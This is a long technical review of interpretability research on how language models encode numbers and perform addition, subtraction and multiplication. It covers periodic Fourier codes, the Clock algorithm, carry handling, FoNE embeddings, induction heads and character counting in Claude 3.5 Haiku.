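The nine-digit networks all learned the same representation, which had sharp peaks and let probes recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly. A circular probe on one of the networks read the last digit correctly 84% of the time.

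The single-token networks did not share a common representation of numbers. Those trained with Muon had peaks at periods unrelated to decimal notation. Of the two trained with AdamW, one suddenly began to solve unseen sums after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. Probes for remainders stayed near chance in all cases, even in the network that learned to add. The circular probe scored 11%, compared with 10% for guessing. Similarly, the GPT-2-XL network that Zhou and colleagues trained on single-token sums without pretraining added fairly well without the usual periodic peaks.

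### How splitting a number creates modular addition

The reason for the difference, according to Fu and colleagues, is what each output token has to contain. Suppose that the tokens of the two numbers are a₂, a₁, a₀ and b₂, b₁, b₀, with the last three digits in a₀ and b₀. Each token of the answer is then

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000,

where γᵢ is the carry from the token to its right. It is 0 or 1, and γ₀ is always 0.

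For 482,915,307 + 236,408,951, this gives

- c₀ = (307 + 951) mod 1000 = 258, with a carry of 1
- c₁ = (915 + 408 + 1) mod 1000 = 324, with a carry of 1
- c₂ = (482 + 236 + 1) mod 1000 = 719

so the answer is 719,324,258. The last token is pure modular addition, the toy networks' task with 1000 in place of 113. The network must answer 258 both for 307 + 951 and for 107 + 151, although the true sums differ by 1,000. These networks also use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the pressure to produce the right remainder acts directly on the number embeddings.

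Single-token sums never exceed 999, so a + b = c holds modulo 1000, modulo 1111 or with no modulus. The network can represent numbers in any way that gets the sums right, and the seed and optimizer influence which representation it learns.

The two versions also differ in other ways. There are only about 500,000 single-token sums, and the networks saw each one roughly 1,000 times, which encourages memorisation. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison on six-digit addition. The network learned the decimal code with a tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits, but not with one that gives most six-digit numbers a single token. However, the second tokenizer needs close to a million number tokens, each of which is rare in the training data, so the network may have had too little training on each number. Training single-token networks on (a + b) mod 1000 would separate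 the effect of wrapping around from that of splitting.

The carry equation explains why a network would learn some code for addition modulo 1000, but not why that code has periods of 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that the task favours high Fourier power for T = 1000 and therefore for all the divisors of 1000. However, their measure for T = 1000 adds up the power at every frequency except the constant one, so it is high whenever the number vectors differ from one another, even if none of the power is at period 10. A network could add modulo 1000 using only circles on which each of the 1,000 numbers has its own position, as the toy network did for addition modulo 113.

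### Other bases and the Chinese remainder theorem

If the periods come from decimal notation, a different base should produce different periods. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16.

| Base | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | none |

In base 16, the Fourier peaks were at arbitrary frequencies. The base-15 network encoded remainders modulo 3, which the same team's small language models trained on decimal text barely did. This difference is the best evidence that the numeral system determines the periods.

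Fu and colleagues explain the pattern with the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if two whole numbers p and q have no common factor, the remainders modulo p and modulo q together determine the remainder modulo pq. For example, the last digit of 7 + 8 can be found from remainders modulo 2 and 5, which are (1, 2) for 7 and (0, 3) for 8. Adding the pairs gives (1, 5), which reduces to (1, 0), and 5 is the only digit with those remainders. A network can therefore split addition modulo 10 into two smaller, independent problems, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2, and Fu and colleagues think the base-16 network had too little incentive to learn even the remainder modulo 2.

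The theorem doesn't explain the base-16 result very well. Whether a sum is even depends only on whether the two numbers are even, in base 16 just as in base 10. Parity alone would let the network rule out half of the possible last digits, and remainders modulo 4 and 8 would narrow them further. The theorem requires independent parts only for rebuilding the full remainder from smaller ones.

It also fits the decimal case less well than it seems to, because the carry equation involves addition modulo 1000, and the theorem splits 1000 into 8 and 125, not into 2 and 5. Networks can also learn to represent remainders modulo powers of 2 well. In the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, the probe's kappa was 98.4% modulo 4 and 95.4% modulo 8. That model learned from text, so this doesn't show what training on addition alone would produce.

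The toy networks are a stronger counterexample, because they learn circles when trained on addition modulo 113, which is prime and can't be split. Probes for small remainders would miss those circles, which don't group numbers by remainder. The base-16 network might have a similar code, since it has peaks at unexpected frequencies and the probes failed. Deleting those frequencies and measuring the effect on the network's sums would be a better test than more probes.

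A side experiment in *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the theorem little support. It tested modular addition with ordinary number tokens. Accuracy was only 18% modulo 100, which splits into 4 and 25, factors with no common divisor above 1. It was higher for two moduli that can't be split this way, at 99.99% modulo 113 and 70% modulo 256. But accuracy was below 1% modulo 97, which is prime like 113, so the results are too erratic to establish a different rule. They do show that having such factors is not enough to make modular addition easy to learn.

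### Building the circles in by hand

*FoNE*, short for Fourier Number Embedding, is mainly a constructive test of periodic codes. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, gave networks a periodic code from the start instead of waiting for them to learn one. Each number becomes a single token, and its vector contains the pair

φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

for a series of periods that are powers of 10. Numbers with decimals need shorter periods. For 4.17, the periods are 0.1, 1 and 10, and the three pairs encode the remainders 0.07, 0.17 and 4.17.

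With periods of 10 and 100, the angles for 18 are 288° and 64.8°, the same as on the GPT-J helix. The angles for 64 are 144° and 230.4°. Adding the two numbers' angles for each period and dropping any full turns gives 72° and 295.2°, the angles for 82. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) express this as a rule in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. If each sine and cosine pair is treated as a complex number, multiplying the codes for two numbers period by period gives exactly the code for their sum. This multiplication is the Clock algorithm when written out in sines and cosines.

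FoNE's code makes the sum easy to compute, but the network must still turn the angles into digits. FoNE reads each digit of the answer by comparing two output values with ten evenly spaced points on a circle. For the tens digit, 82 is at 295.2°, and the nearest point is 288°, which correctly stands for 8. But 89 is at 320.4°, closer to the point for 9 than to the point for 8, so the network has to learn to round down.

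With this code, a network with about 38 million parameters needed 6,400 examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit addition with decimals. Networks with ordinary tokens, either one per digit or Llama's usual groups of digits, needed 64 times as many (409,600). With plenty of data, the accuracies were much closer, at 100% for FoNE, 99.85% for single digits and 97.94% for Llama's groups. When the team divided longer numbers into groups of five digits, a network added numbers of up to 60 digits with an average accuracy of 97.42%.

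The code reached 100% accuracy on addition both with periods based on 2, 5 and 10 and with periods based on 10 alone. Addition therefore doesn't need separate waves of period 2 and 5, although pretrained models have them. Zhou and colleagues believe these waves make the code more robust. A version based only on 5 got 1.52% of decimal additions right, because it represents 2 and 7 identically.

The period also doesn't have to match the base. On decimal addition, codes built on 11 and 12 reached 99.99% and 99.78% accuracy, though after 50 passes through the data instead of 4. When the numbers were written in base 5, a code of period 5 reached 100% after 6 passes, and a code of period 8 reached 99.97% after 50. Zhou and colleagues conclude that FoNE works best when its periods match the base. Matching periods did train faster, but mismatched ones can be almost as accurate. Usefulness for addition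 therefore can't fully explain why language models have precisely the decimal periods.

The gains were more modest in a language model. The team added a simplified form of FoNE to a Llama model with about a billion parameters and trained it further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The model scored 59.0% on four-digit addition, compared with 51.4% for a copy trained without FoNE, and their general knowledge scores were almost identical. When the team trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on web text, it predicted words in passages containing numbers better with FoNE than with three other number representations.

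Multiplication is FoNE's main theoretical weakness. Kreitner and colleagues prove that no similarly local rule exists for products when each wave has limited precision, so the network generally has to combine information from many waves of both inputs to find one wave of the answer. FoNE still got 98.56% of products right in its main comparison, while the networks with one token per digit got 81.21%.

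FoNE shows that a network can learn addition much faster if it starts with a periodic code. The paper measures accuracy and doesn't trace how the network combines the codes for the two numbers, so it doesn't show that the trained network runs the Clock.

### How far the causes match

Language models differ from the toy networks in where these features can come from. The toy networks' circles came from their task, whereas ordinary text can produce the decimal periods and at least part of the readable code in a language model without any addition, as the model with isolated numbers shows.

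Multi-token addition is a second route, and it is much closer to the toy case because the last token of the answer is a modular sum. Training on text that contains long sums therefore puts some pressure on a language model to learn modular addition. How much this contributes is unknown. Sums like those in the GPT-J experiments can't create this pressure, because each answer was a single token and nothing wrapped around. The role of weight decay is also unknown, since Fu and colleagues used the same small amount throughout.

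Neither route explains everything in the largest models. The probe's kappa for remainders modulo 3 was 99.8% in Llama 3 8B and 99.4% in Mamba-2.8B, although 3 divides neither 10 nor 1000. The cause may again be the training text, but through dates and clock times, whose cycles of 12, 24 and 60 are all multiples of 3, rather than through decimal notation.

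## Longer numbers, other tokenizers and other operations

Most of what researchers know about addition in pretrained models comes from the easiest case, in which a model adds two short numbers that are each a single token. They mostly studied open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, released by 2024. In longer sums, a model has to write its answer over several tokens and pass carries between them, and researchers know much less about how it does this.

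### Which models have been tested, and for what

The table covers the main experiments that changed something inside a model and measured the effect on its sums. DeepSeek-V3 is included for comparison.

| Model | Experiment | Numbers in the sums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Kantamneni and Tegmark patched and deleted the helix, then traced heads, MLPs and neurons | 0 to 99 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix | 0 to 99 |
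| Llama 3.1 8B | Feucht and colleagues removed 28 neurons and steered circles | Short sums and calendar questions |
| GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | Zhou and colleagues removed frequencies | 0 to 260 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues traced and reversed features | 0 to 99 |
| Llama 3 70B | Nikankin and colleagues removed heuristic neurons; Baeumel and colleagues swapped digit groups | Up to three digits |
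| OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Baeumel and colleagues swapped digit groups | Three digits |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Fu and colleagues probed number embeddings | None |

The experiments on Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 did not test circles, so the causal evidence for circles in open models stops at about 8 billion parameters. There is evidence for periodic number codes in much larger models. Besides the eight models they probed, Fu and colleagues found Fourier spikes in Llama 4, GPT-OSS and Kimi-Linear, but they did not intervene on any pretrained model.

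### 458 + 367 under two tokenizers

Llama 3 has a token for every number up to 999, so it reads "458 + 367 =" as four tokens (458, +, 367, =) and writes 825 as one. It doesn't have to carry between tokens, but it has to find all three digits at once.

Whether a model needs a separate carry step depends on how it represents numbers. A hypothetical model could have circles of period 10, 100 and 1,000 and add angles on each.

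| Circle | 458 | 367 | Summed angle | Answer on that circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 288° | 252° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 208.8° | 241.2° | 90° | Ends in 25 |
| T = 1,000 | 164.88° | 132.12° | 297° | 825 |

Carries need no separate step, because the angle on each larger circle already includes the lower digits. But neighbouring numbers are only 0.36° apart on the largest circle, so the model must represent angles precisely. Levy and Geva proposed one circle per decimal digit, which puts neighbouring digits 36° apart but requires the model to handle carries separately. For example, the tens digits 5 and 6 are at 180° and 216°, which add up to 396°. That is the same position as 36°, the angle for 1. Because the ones digits 8 and 7 add up to more than 9, the model must move the point one more step to reach the correct digit, 2.

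Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B give every digit its own token. They read 4, 5, 8, +, 3, 6, 7, = and write the answer from left to right:

1. To write the 8, the model has to match the 4 with the 3 and add a carry from the right, because 5 + 6 is at least 10.
2. To write the 2, it has to match the 5 with the 6 and add a carry from 8 + 7.
3. To write the 5, it needs only the last digit of 8 + 7.

Each step adds two digits, and any carry, modulo 10. Which digits are added together depends on the lengths of the numbers. In 458 + 67, for example, the first digit of the second number is added to the 5.

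Three-digit tokens lead to the same problems once a number exceeds 999. Llama 3 splits 1995 into 199 and 5 but keeps 367 whole. Their sum, 2362, is split into 236 and 2. To get 236, Llama has to add 199, the 36 from inside 367, and a carry from 5 + 7, so its tokens don't line up with the parts it needs to add. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) cites Singh and Strouse's finding that grouping digits from the right instead improves arithmetic.

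### Looking ahead for a carry

*The Lookahead Limitation* investigates how models predict carries from digits they haven't written yet. The team trained linear probes on Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to read each digit of a three-digit sum just before the model wrote its first token. In Llama, the probes recovered all three digits, as expected, because its first token contains all three. In Mistral and Gemma, they recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well, but their accuracy on the units digit was below 24% at every layer.

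The team therefore proposed that models look only one digit ahead. When adding two numbers, this is enough unless the next pair of digits sums to 9. In 147 + 255, the tens digits give 4 + 5 = 9, so the hundreds digit of the sum depends on whether the units carry, which a model could not determine from the tens alone.

Mistral and Gemma did have trouble with these sums. Their accuracy on the hundreds digit was 99% to 100% when one digit of lookahead was enough, but 71% to 86% when it was not. Each of these figures comes from only 100 sums. Llama made almost no errors on the same sums, but it had similar trouble with six-digit numbers, where its answers take two tokens. It was much less accurate on the last digit of its first token in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds into the thousands.

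If models guessed on the hard sums, however, they should get only 50% of them right. The rule also fits less well when more numbers are added together. The team calculated the rule's expected accuracy by treating every possible sum of a column of digits as equally likely. The expected accuracy is lower if the digits themselves are equally likely. The carry is then uncertain in (k − 1)/10 of cases when adding k numbers, for k up to ten, and half of the guesses are wrong. The measured accuracies are for the hundreds digit, with one solved example in the prompt.

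| Numbers added | Rule, as published | Rule, equally likely digits | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

Gemma did better than the rule allows in every row, so it probably gets some information from further to the right. Mistral did much worse than the rule with four or more numbers.

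A rough estimate of size could explain the errors on two-number sums at least as well as a one-digit lookahead. When the tens digits sum to 9, the numbers formed by the last two digits add up to between 90 and 108. To find the hundreds digit, the model only has to determine whether this total reaches 100, and a slightly noisy estimate would usually be right. Such an estimate would also explain why the units digit was hard to read with probes. *Close enough?* describes a similar explanation by Wen and colleagues, who attribute off-by-one errors in long additions to noise that pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary. With a one-digit lookahead, totals of 90 and 99 should be equally hard, while a noisy estimate should fail mostly near 100.

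These experiments measured accuracy and trained probes but did not intervene on the models. They suggest which digits a model uses, but not how it combines them.

### Changing a digit without its carry

The digit-swapping experiments in *Modular Arithmetic* do intervene on the model's neurons, and they included a test of carries. Baeumel and colleagues first confirmed that the method works in models other than Llama 3 8B. In additions without carries, swapping one digit's group of neurons produced exactly the intended answer in 44% to 54% of cases in OLMo 2 7B, depending on the digit. The rate was only 15% to 33.5% in Llama 3 70B, so the groups may capture less of the mechanism in the larger model.

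For the carry test, they ran Llama 3 8B on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the units group's activations with those from 347 + 415 = 762. In the second sum, the units add up to 12, which gives a units digit of 2 and carries a ten. The model should then answer 582 if the group held both the digit and the carry, or 572 if it held only the digit. Across 200 pairs, the probability of the answer without the carry rose much more. A test of carries from the tens to the hundreds gave the same result. The model seems to determine carries somewhere outside these groups.

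This result is also relevant to the idea that a model combines a last digit with an estimate of size, as GPT-2-XL and Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to. In the example, the original sum is 578, so a model that kept its estimate and produced the nearest number ending in 2 would answer 582, not 572. But this prediction applies only when the units digit drops by more than 5, and the published result averages over all pairs. Separating the pairs by the size of the drop would show whether Llama 3 8B really differs from the other two models.

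Results from Gemma 2 9B, which outputs one digit at a time, fit a short lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues found no neurons that distinguished problems by their units digits when the model was about to output the hundreds digit. A group of neurons for the tens digit appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank. Swapping the hundreds group changed the output digit almost every time, but that group contained 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer, so this is weak evidence of a specialised circuit.

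Even a successful carry intervention can mislead. In one benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers try to find a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Switching it off in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports spurious features in this task that pass such tests through pathways other than the one researchers are looking for. Makelov and colleagues described a similar problem with patched subspaces.

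### Periodic codes in long numbers

Fu and colleagues tested whether remainders can still be read from a model's vectors when a number spans several tokens. For numbers up to 999,999, they probed the last token's vector in the middle layer of seven pretrained models, none larger than 8 billion parameters. Cohen's kappa was at least 98% for the last digit and 88% to 99% for the remainder modulo 1000. They did not test DeepSeek-V3, which is larger, so the result for that model applies only to numbers from 0 to 999.

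They consider this a hard test because the last token alone does not determine the number, but that token often does determine the remainder. In Llama, the last token of 458,367 is 367, which is the remainder modulo 1000. The probes could not recover remainders modulo 7, which also depend on the earlier tokens. They do report success modulo 10,000, which requires the token before the last. This is better evidence that a model combines the parts of a long number, but it does not show that the model adds them on circles.

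### Subtraction and multiplication

A model with number circles could subtract by rotating them the other way, with the same neurons it uses for addition or different ones. Llama 3 8B mostly uses different ones. Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons per digit and layer for each operation, and found an average overlap of 19% for units, 9% for tens and 20% for hundreds. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether Llama's 28 addition neurons also help with subtraction questions such as "what month is 4 months before July?"

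The evidence for circles in multiplication is weaker. In GPT-J, the helix preserved less of the effect on multiplication than PCA did. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of a multiplication mechanism, but it studies a two-layer network with four attention heads per layer, trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. That network is closer to the toy networks than to a pretrained language model.

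To find digit k of a product, counting from the right, the network has to compute

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k, then cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10,

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the previous digit. For 12 × 34, s₀ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. Next, s₁ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. Finally, s₂ is 1 × 3, and the carry makes it 4, so the product is 408. The middle digits of a long product depend on many pairs of digits at once.

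Bai and colleagues first trained the network with the working written out, then removed eight tokens of it after every pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. They also wrote all numbers backwards, so that carries moved in the same direction as the writing. The network got all 1,000 test products right. An identical network and a 12-layer one, both trained without the working, got about 1% right.

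In the successful network, each first-layer attention head attends to one digit from each number and stores the pair at an earlier token. Second-layer heads then collect the pairs needed for the next digit. A first-layer head's output is a weighted sum of one vector for each digit, which identifies the pair without multiplying the digits. A later nonlinear step must do the multiplication, although Bai and colleagues describe the first-layer heads as producing the partial products.

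Fourier features appear mainly just before the network outputs a digit. In its final layer, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. This shape combines a circle of period 5 with parity. Six functions (a constant, parity, and a sine and cosine for each of the periods 10 and 5) fit the final layer with a median R² of 0.99 and the digit embeddings with 0.84. The same functions would fit ten random values with an average R² of 0.56, so the result for the final layer is much more convincing than the one for the embeddings.

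Bai and colleagues did not intervene on these features, so the features may only be a convenient format for the output. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that carry values also form a ring in a multiplication network. Carries run from small to large without wrapping around, so this ring could be the kind of arch that PCA produces from any smoothly ordered set.

### Reasoning-trained models

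Newer models often write out their working before answering, which changes the problem of carrying. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each of three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model solved sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

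Linear probes could read the carries about equally well after the first and last stages. But when Dalton tried to switch a carry on or off, the rest of the answer rarely changed as intended. Distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues used on Llama, produced the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases after the first stage and 8 of 64 after the last, and activation patching never produced it. The carry may be spread over more of the network than these methods changed, or the model may not use a separate carry at all.

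Dalton also objects that no earlier study found a representation that changes a digit and correctly updates the resulting carry. This is a fair criticism of the digit-swapping experiments, but it applies less to the GPT-J experiments, where patching in the helix for an entire number raised the logit of the correct sum even when the sum required a carry.

The written working had a clearer effect than the internal carries. All three versions of the model were more accurate when they continued from working written by the final version. A model that writes down a carry can read it back later instead of holding it internally while it works out the other digits.

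As far as Dalton knows, nobody has shown that a large reasoning model internally uses any conventional algorithm, including the Clock. Each line of written working still contains a small sum, much like those GPT-J solves in a single step, and a model could use circles to compute it. Dalton's experiments don't rule this out, because they tested carries.

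## How far toy findings guided the discoveries

Kantamneni and Tegmark took their explanation of GPT-J's addition from the toy networks. Other teams began by locating the components that matter for arithmetic, searching for unusual features, or studying wrong answers. The evidence for how each team began comes mostly from their papers. Papers tend to present results in a logical order rather than the order in which the work happened, so they give an incomplete picture of how the ideas spread.

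### A hypothesis from the toy networks

Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they took "inspiration" from Nanda and colleagues when they proposed that language models add with the Clock. They trace the idea further back to Ziming Liu and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that small transformers generalise on modular addition when they learn circular representations. Tegmark also co-authored three of the related studies: Liu's paper, *The Clock and the Pizza* and the study that found calendar circles in language models.

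The toy networks contributed less to the GPT-J study than its title suggests. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the periods 2, 5 and 10 by inspecting GPT-J, and Zhou and colleagues had already reported such periods in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of patching in a fitted shape from Engels and colleagues, and their interest in layer 0 from Nikankin and colleagues.

The toy networks mainly supplied the middle step of the account, in which the codes for two numbers become a code for their sum. This step also has the weakest evidence.

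### Starting from components, features or errors

Nikankin and colleagues started with the more general question of whether language models learn an algorithm for arithmetic or memorise their training data. They patched MLPs and attention heads to find the important ones, narrowed these down to neurons, and then tried to describe what the neurons do.

The explanation of arithmetic neurons drew on earlier research on language models. In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP neuron works like an entry in a memory. Its input weights match a pattern in the text, such as a topic or a phrase, and its output vector promotes words that fit the pattern. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 and promotes those numbers works the same way.

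Locating components first doesn't remove the influence of earlier ideas. Two teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and each described the neurons in terms it already knew. Nikankin and colleagues wrote of memory entries, and Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote of waves.

Engels and colleagues came closest to finding circles without looking for them, since their search favoured any feature that needs more than one dimension. But two of the five team members, Tegmark and Eric Michaud, had also worked on Liu's paper about circles in toy networks, which could have made circles easier to notice when the team inspected the results by eye. The toy networks' influence is clearer in the team's next step, which was to test the circles on calendar arithmetic and suggest the Clock and the Pizza as possible mechanisms.

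Levy and Geva started from errors in single digits of Llama 3 8B's answers, and found similar errors when GPT-4o added 20 numbers. These errors led them to the idea that models store each digit separately. Llama also got about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, even though there are 10¹⁴ such problems, far too many for the training data to contain.

The errors suggested that the models represent each digit separately, but not that they represent digits on circles. Levy and Geva took the circular probe from Engels and colleagues. Linear probes showed similar trends but were less accurate than circular ones. Levy and Geva mention the toy networks only as related work.

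### A prediction that failed

Feucht and colleagues combined several of these approaches. They began with a prediction, based on the toy networks, that Llama adds months modulo 12. They first located the step where the two inputs combine and found that Llama adds ordinary numbers there instead. They then used probes to look for circles inside that step. The failed prediction was still useful because it was precise enough for an experiment to refute.

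Goodfire writes of the same work that "we wouldn't have discovered this mechanism" without earlier research, in particular the finding that language models represent numbers with Fourier features. This seems true of only part of the result. The team located layer 18, selected the 28 neurons and made the model answer "6+8=" with "February" without using any Fourier features. Earlier research mattered more for explaining what the groups of neurons do, though even without it, a plot of each neuron's average activation against the sum would have shown that the activation repeats.

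### Induction heads

Researchers have also carried other mechanisms over from small models to large ones. The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose that a model has to continue this text:

Vera Lopez opened the door. Vera

If each word is one token, two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "Lopez":

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position. The vector at "Lopez" now records that the previous token was "Vera".
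2. The head in the later layer, which is the induction head, works at the second "Vera". It looks for a position where the previous token was "Vera", finds "Lopez" and raises the logit of that token.

The same two steps work on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so the heads don't depend on a memorised table of common word pairs.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) built on the team's 2021 discovery of induction heads in two-layer transformers without MLPs. One-layer models had none, because an induction head needs information that an earlier layer has written.

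The 2022 paper proposed that induction heads might explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In the 34 transformers they studied, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared at the same time. When the team changed the architecture in a way that affected when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

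Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, and they called their case preliminary. Many of their measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, and they argued that the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

Later summaries were less cautious. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that the paper found in-context learning to be "primarily driven by induction attention heads". Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings carry over to the most complex models, and listed arithmetic among the behaviours that induction heads appear to support. Copying can help a model follow the format of solved examples, but it can't produce a sum that isn't in the prompt. Later studies found that MLPs do most of the computation needed to produce such a sum.

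### What changed in larger models

Copying also can't explain every kind of in-context learning. In the prompt "cold: hot, tall: short, dark:", the answer "light" doesn't appear, so the model has to infer that it should give opposites. Some attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined these heads in GPT-J. Several of them attended to the example answers, as induction heads might, but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

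Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head two scores:

- **Induction.** They showed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that had followed the current one the first time.
- **Function vectors.** They gave the model examples with shuffled answers and replaced the head's output with its average output on correct examples. The score was the resulting rise in the model's output for the right answer.

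In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. But heads with high function-vector scores also tended to have fairly high induction scores, so removing induction heads can also remove function-vector heads by accident. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy (the share of right answers after a few examples in the prompt) about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

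Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict with the earlier work to the choice of measure. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads had more effect on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, while removing function-vector heads had more effect on few-shot accuracy. The importance of the two kinds of head also changed with model size, which weakens the argument from continuity. The two mechanisms are still related, because many function-vector heads started as induction heads during training, and the reverse never happened.

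Induction heads therefore also appear in larger models, but the claim that they drive few-shot learning did not hold there. Similarly, periodic number codes appear in many language models, but researchers need separate evidence to show how each model uses them.

Moving from small models to large ones was also easier for induction heads than for the Clock algorithm. The two-layer models were already language models, and researchers can run the same test with random tokens on models of any size. GPT-J differs from a network trained on addition modulo 113 in both task and size, and no equally simple test can identify a Clock.

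### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curved number code with a different use while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. A space and "tin" would bring it to 46, but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku should start a new line before "aluminum".

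Haiku represents the number of characters in the line as a position along a curve. For counts from 1 to 150, six dimensions capture 95% of the variance, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. When the team replaced this part of the representation with the average for a different count, Haiku changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

Certain attention heads compare the count with the line width. We can see the principle in a simplified version with a single circle. Let i be the count, k the line width and w the angle for one character. The head rotates the code for i by a fixed offset e and multiplies it by the code for k, which gives an attention score of

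cos(w(i + e))cos(wk) + sin(w(i + e))sin(wk) = cos(w(k − i − e)).

This score is highest when the line has e characters left. With a limit of 50 and an offset of 5, it peaks at character 45. If Haiku stored both numbers on straight lines, the score would be proportional to i × k, which keeps rising instead of peaking near the limit.

The toy networks' output weights compare a sum with each candidate answer in much the same way. But each of these heads rotates the count by a fixed amount rather than adding two variable angles. A single head's output is also ambiguous. One head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and Haiku combines several heads with different offsets to tell such cases apart.

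Haiku does have to add up token lengths to get the character count, but it doesn't seem to use the Clock for that either. Several attention heads roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The sum of their outputs gives a position on the curve.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why the curve has ripples. A model benefits when neighbouring counts have similar vectors and distant counts have unrelated ones. It could achieve this exactly with 150 dimensions, but with only a few, the best approximation keeps the strongest waves and drops the rest, which leaves some similarity between distant counts. Their calculation places the counts on a ring for convenience and uses the same mathematics as the theory of month circles by Karkada and colleagues. A helix-like code can therefore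 result from fitting many values into a few dimensions, even if the quantity never wraps around.

The team first tried probes and patching rather than starting from the toy networks. They had little success, partly because they trained probes for a single straight line. Such a probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so it gives no obvious sign that the representation is curved. The team was therefore misled by expecting a line, not by expecting a circle. They made progress when they looked at features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder and noticed that neighbouring features covered overlapping ranges of counts.

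### How the toy results helped and misled

Researchers would probably have found periodic codes in language models without the toy networks. The unlabelled search by Engels and colleagues found circles, and Gould and colleagues found features for last digits while studying heads that count upwards. Gurnee and colleagues also point to a 2023 blog post by Adam Yedidia, which described a helix in the vectors GPT-2 uses for token positions. The toy networks contributed much more to the idea that a model combines two angles into a third. That idea gave researchers a reason to look for a code for the sum, and the terms "Clock" and "Pizza" to describe how a model might compute it.

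The same idea can lead researchers to treat a circle as evidence of addition. The training experiments by Fu and colleagues show that a model can learn part of a helical code for numbers without doing any addition. Yet Gurnee and colleagues say earlier research found numbers arranged in a helix "to enable certain matrix multiplication based addition algorithms".

A circle can also suggest that the positions between its points have a meaning. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 16-token excerpts from web text, each ending in a weekday. They replaced the weekday with each of the other six to distinguish a shift that affects every day equally from a rotation around the circle. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together and did not systematically move them into the gaps between points.

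Researchers have borrowed the toy studies' ideas more readily than their tests. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, adopted the Clock algorithm but did not report running the test that Zhong and colleagues had used to distinguish it from the Pizza algorithm.
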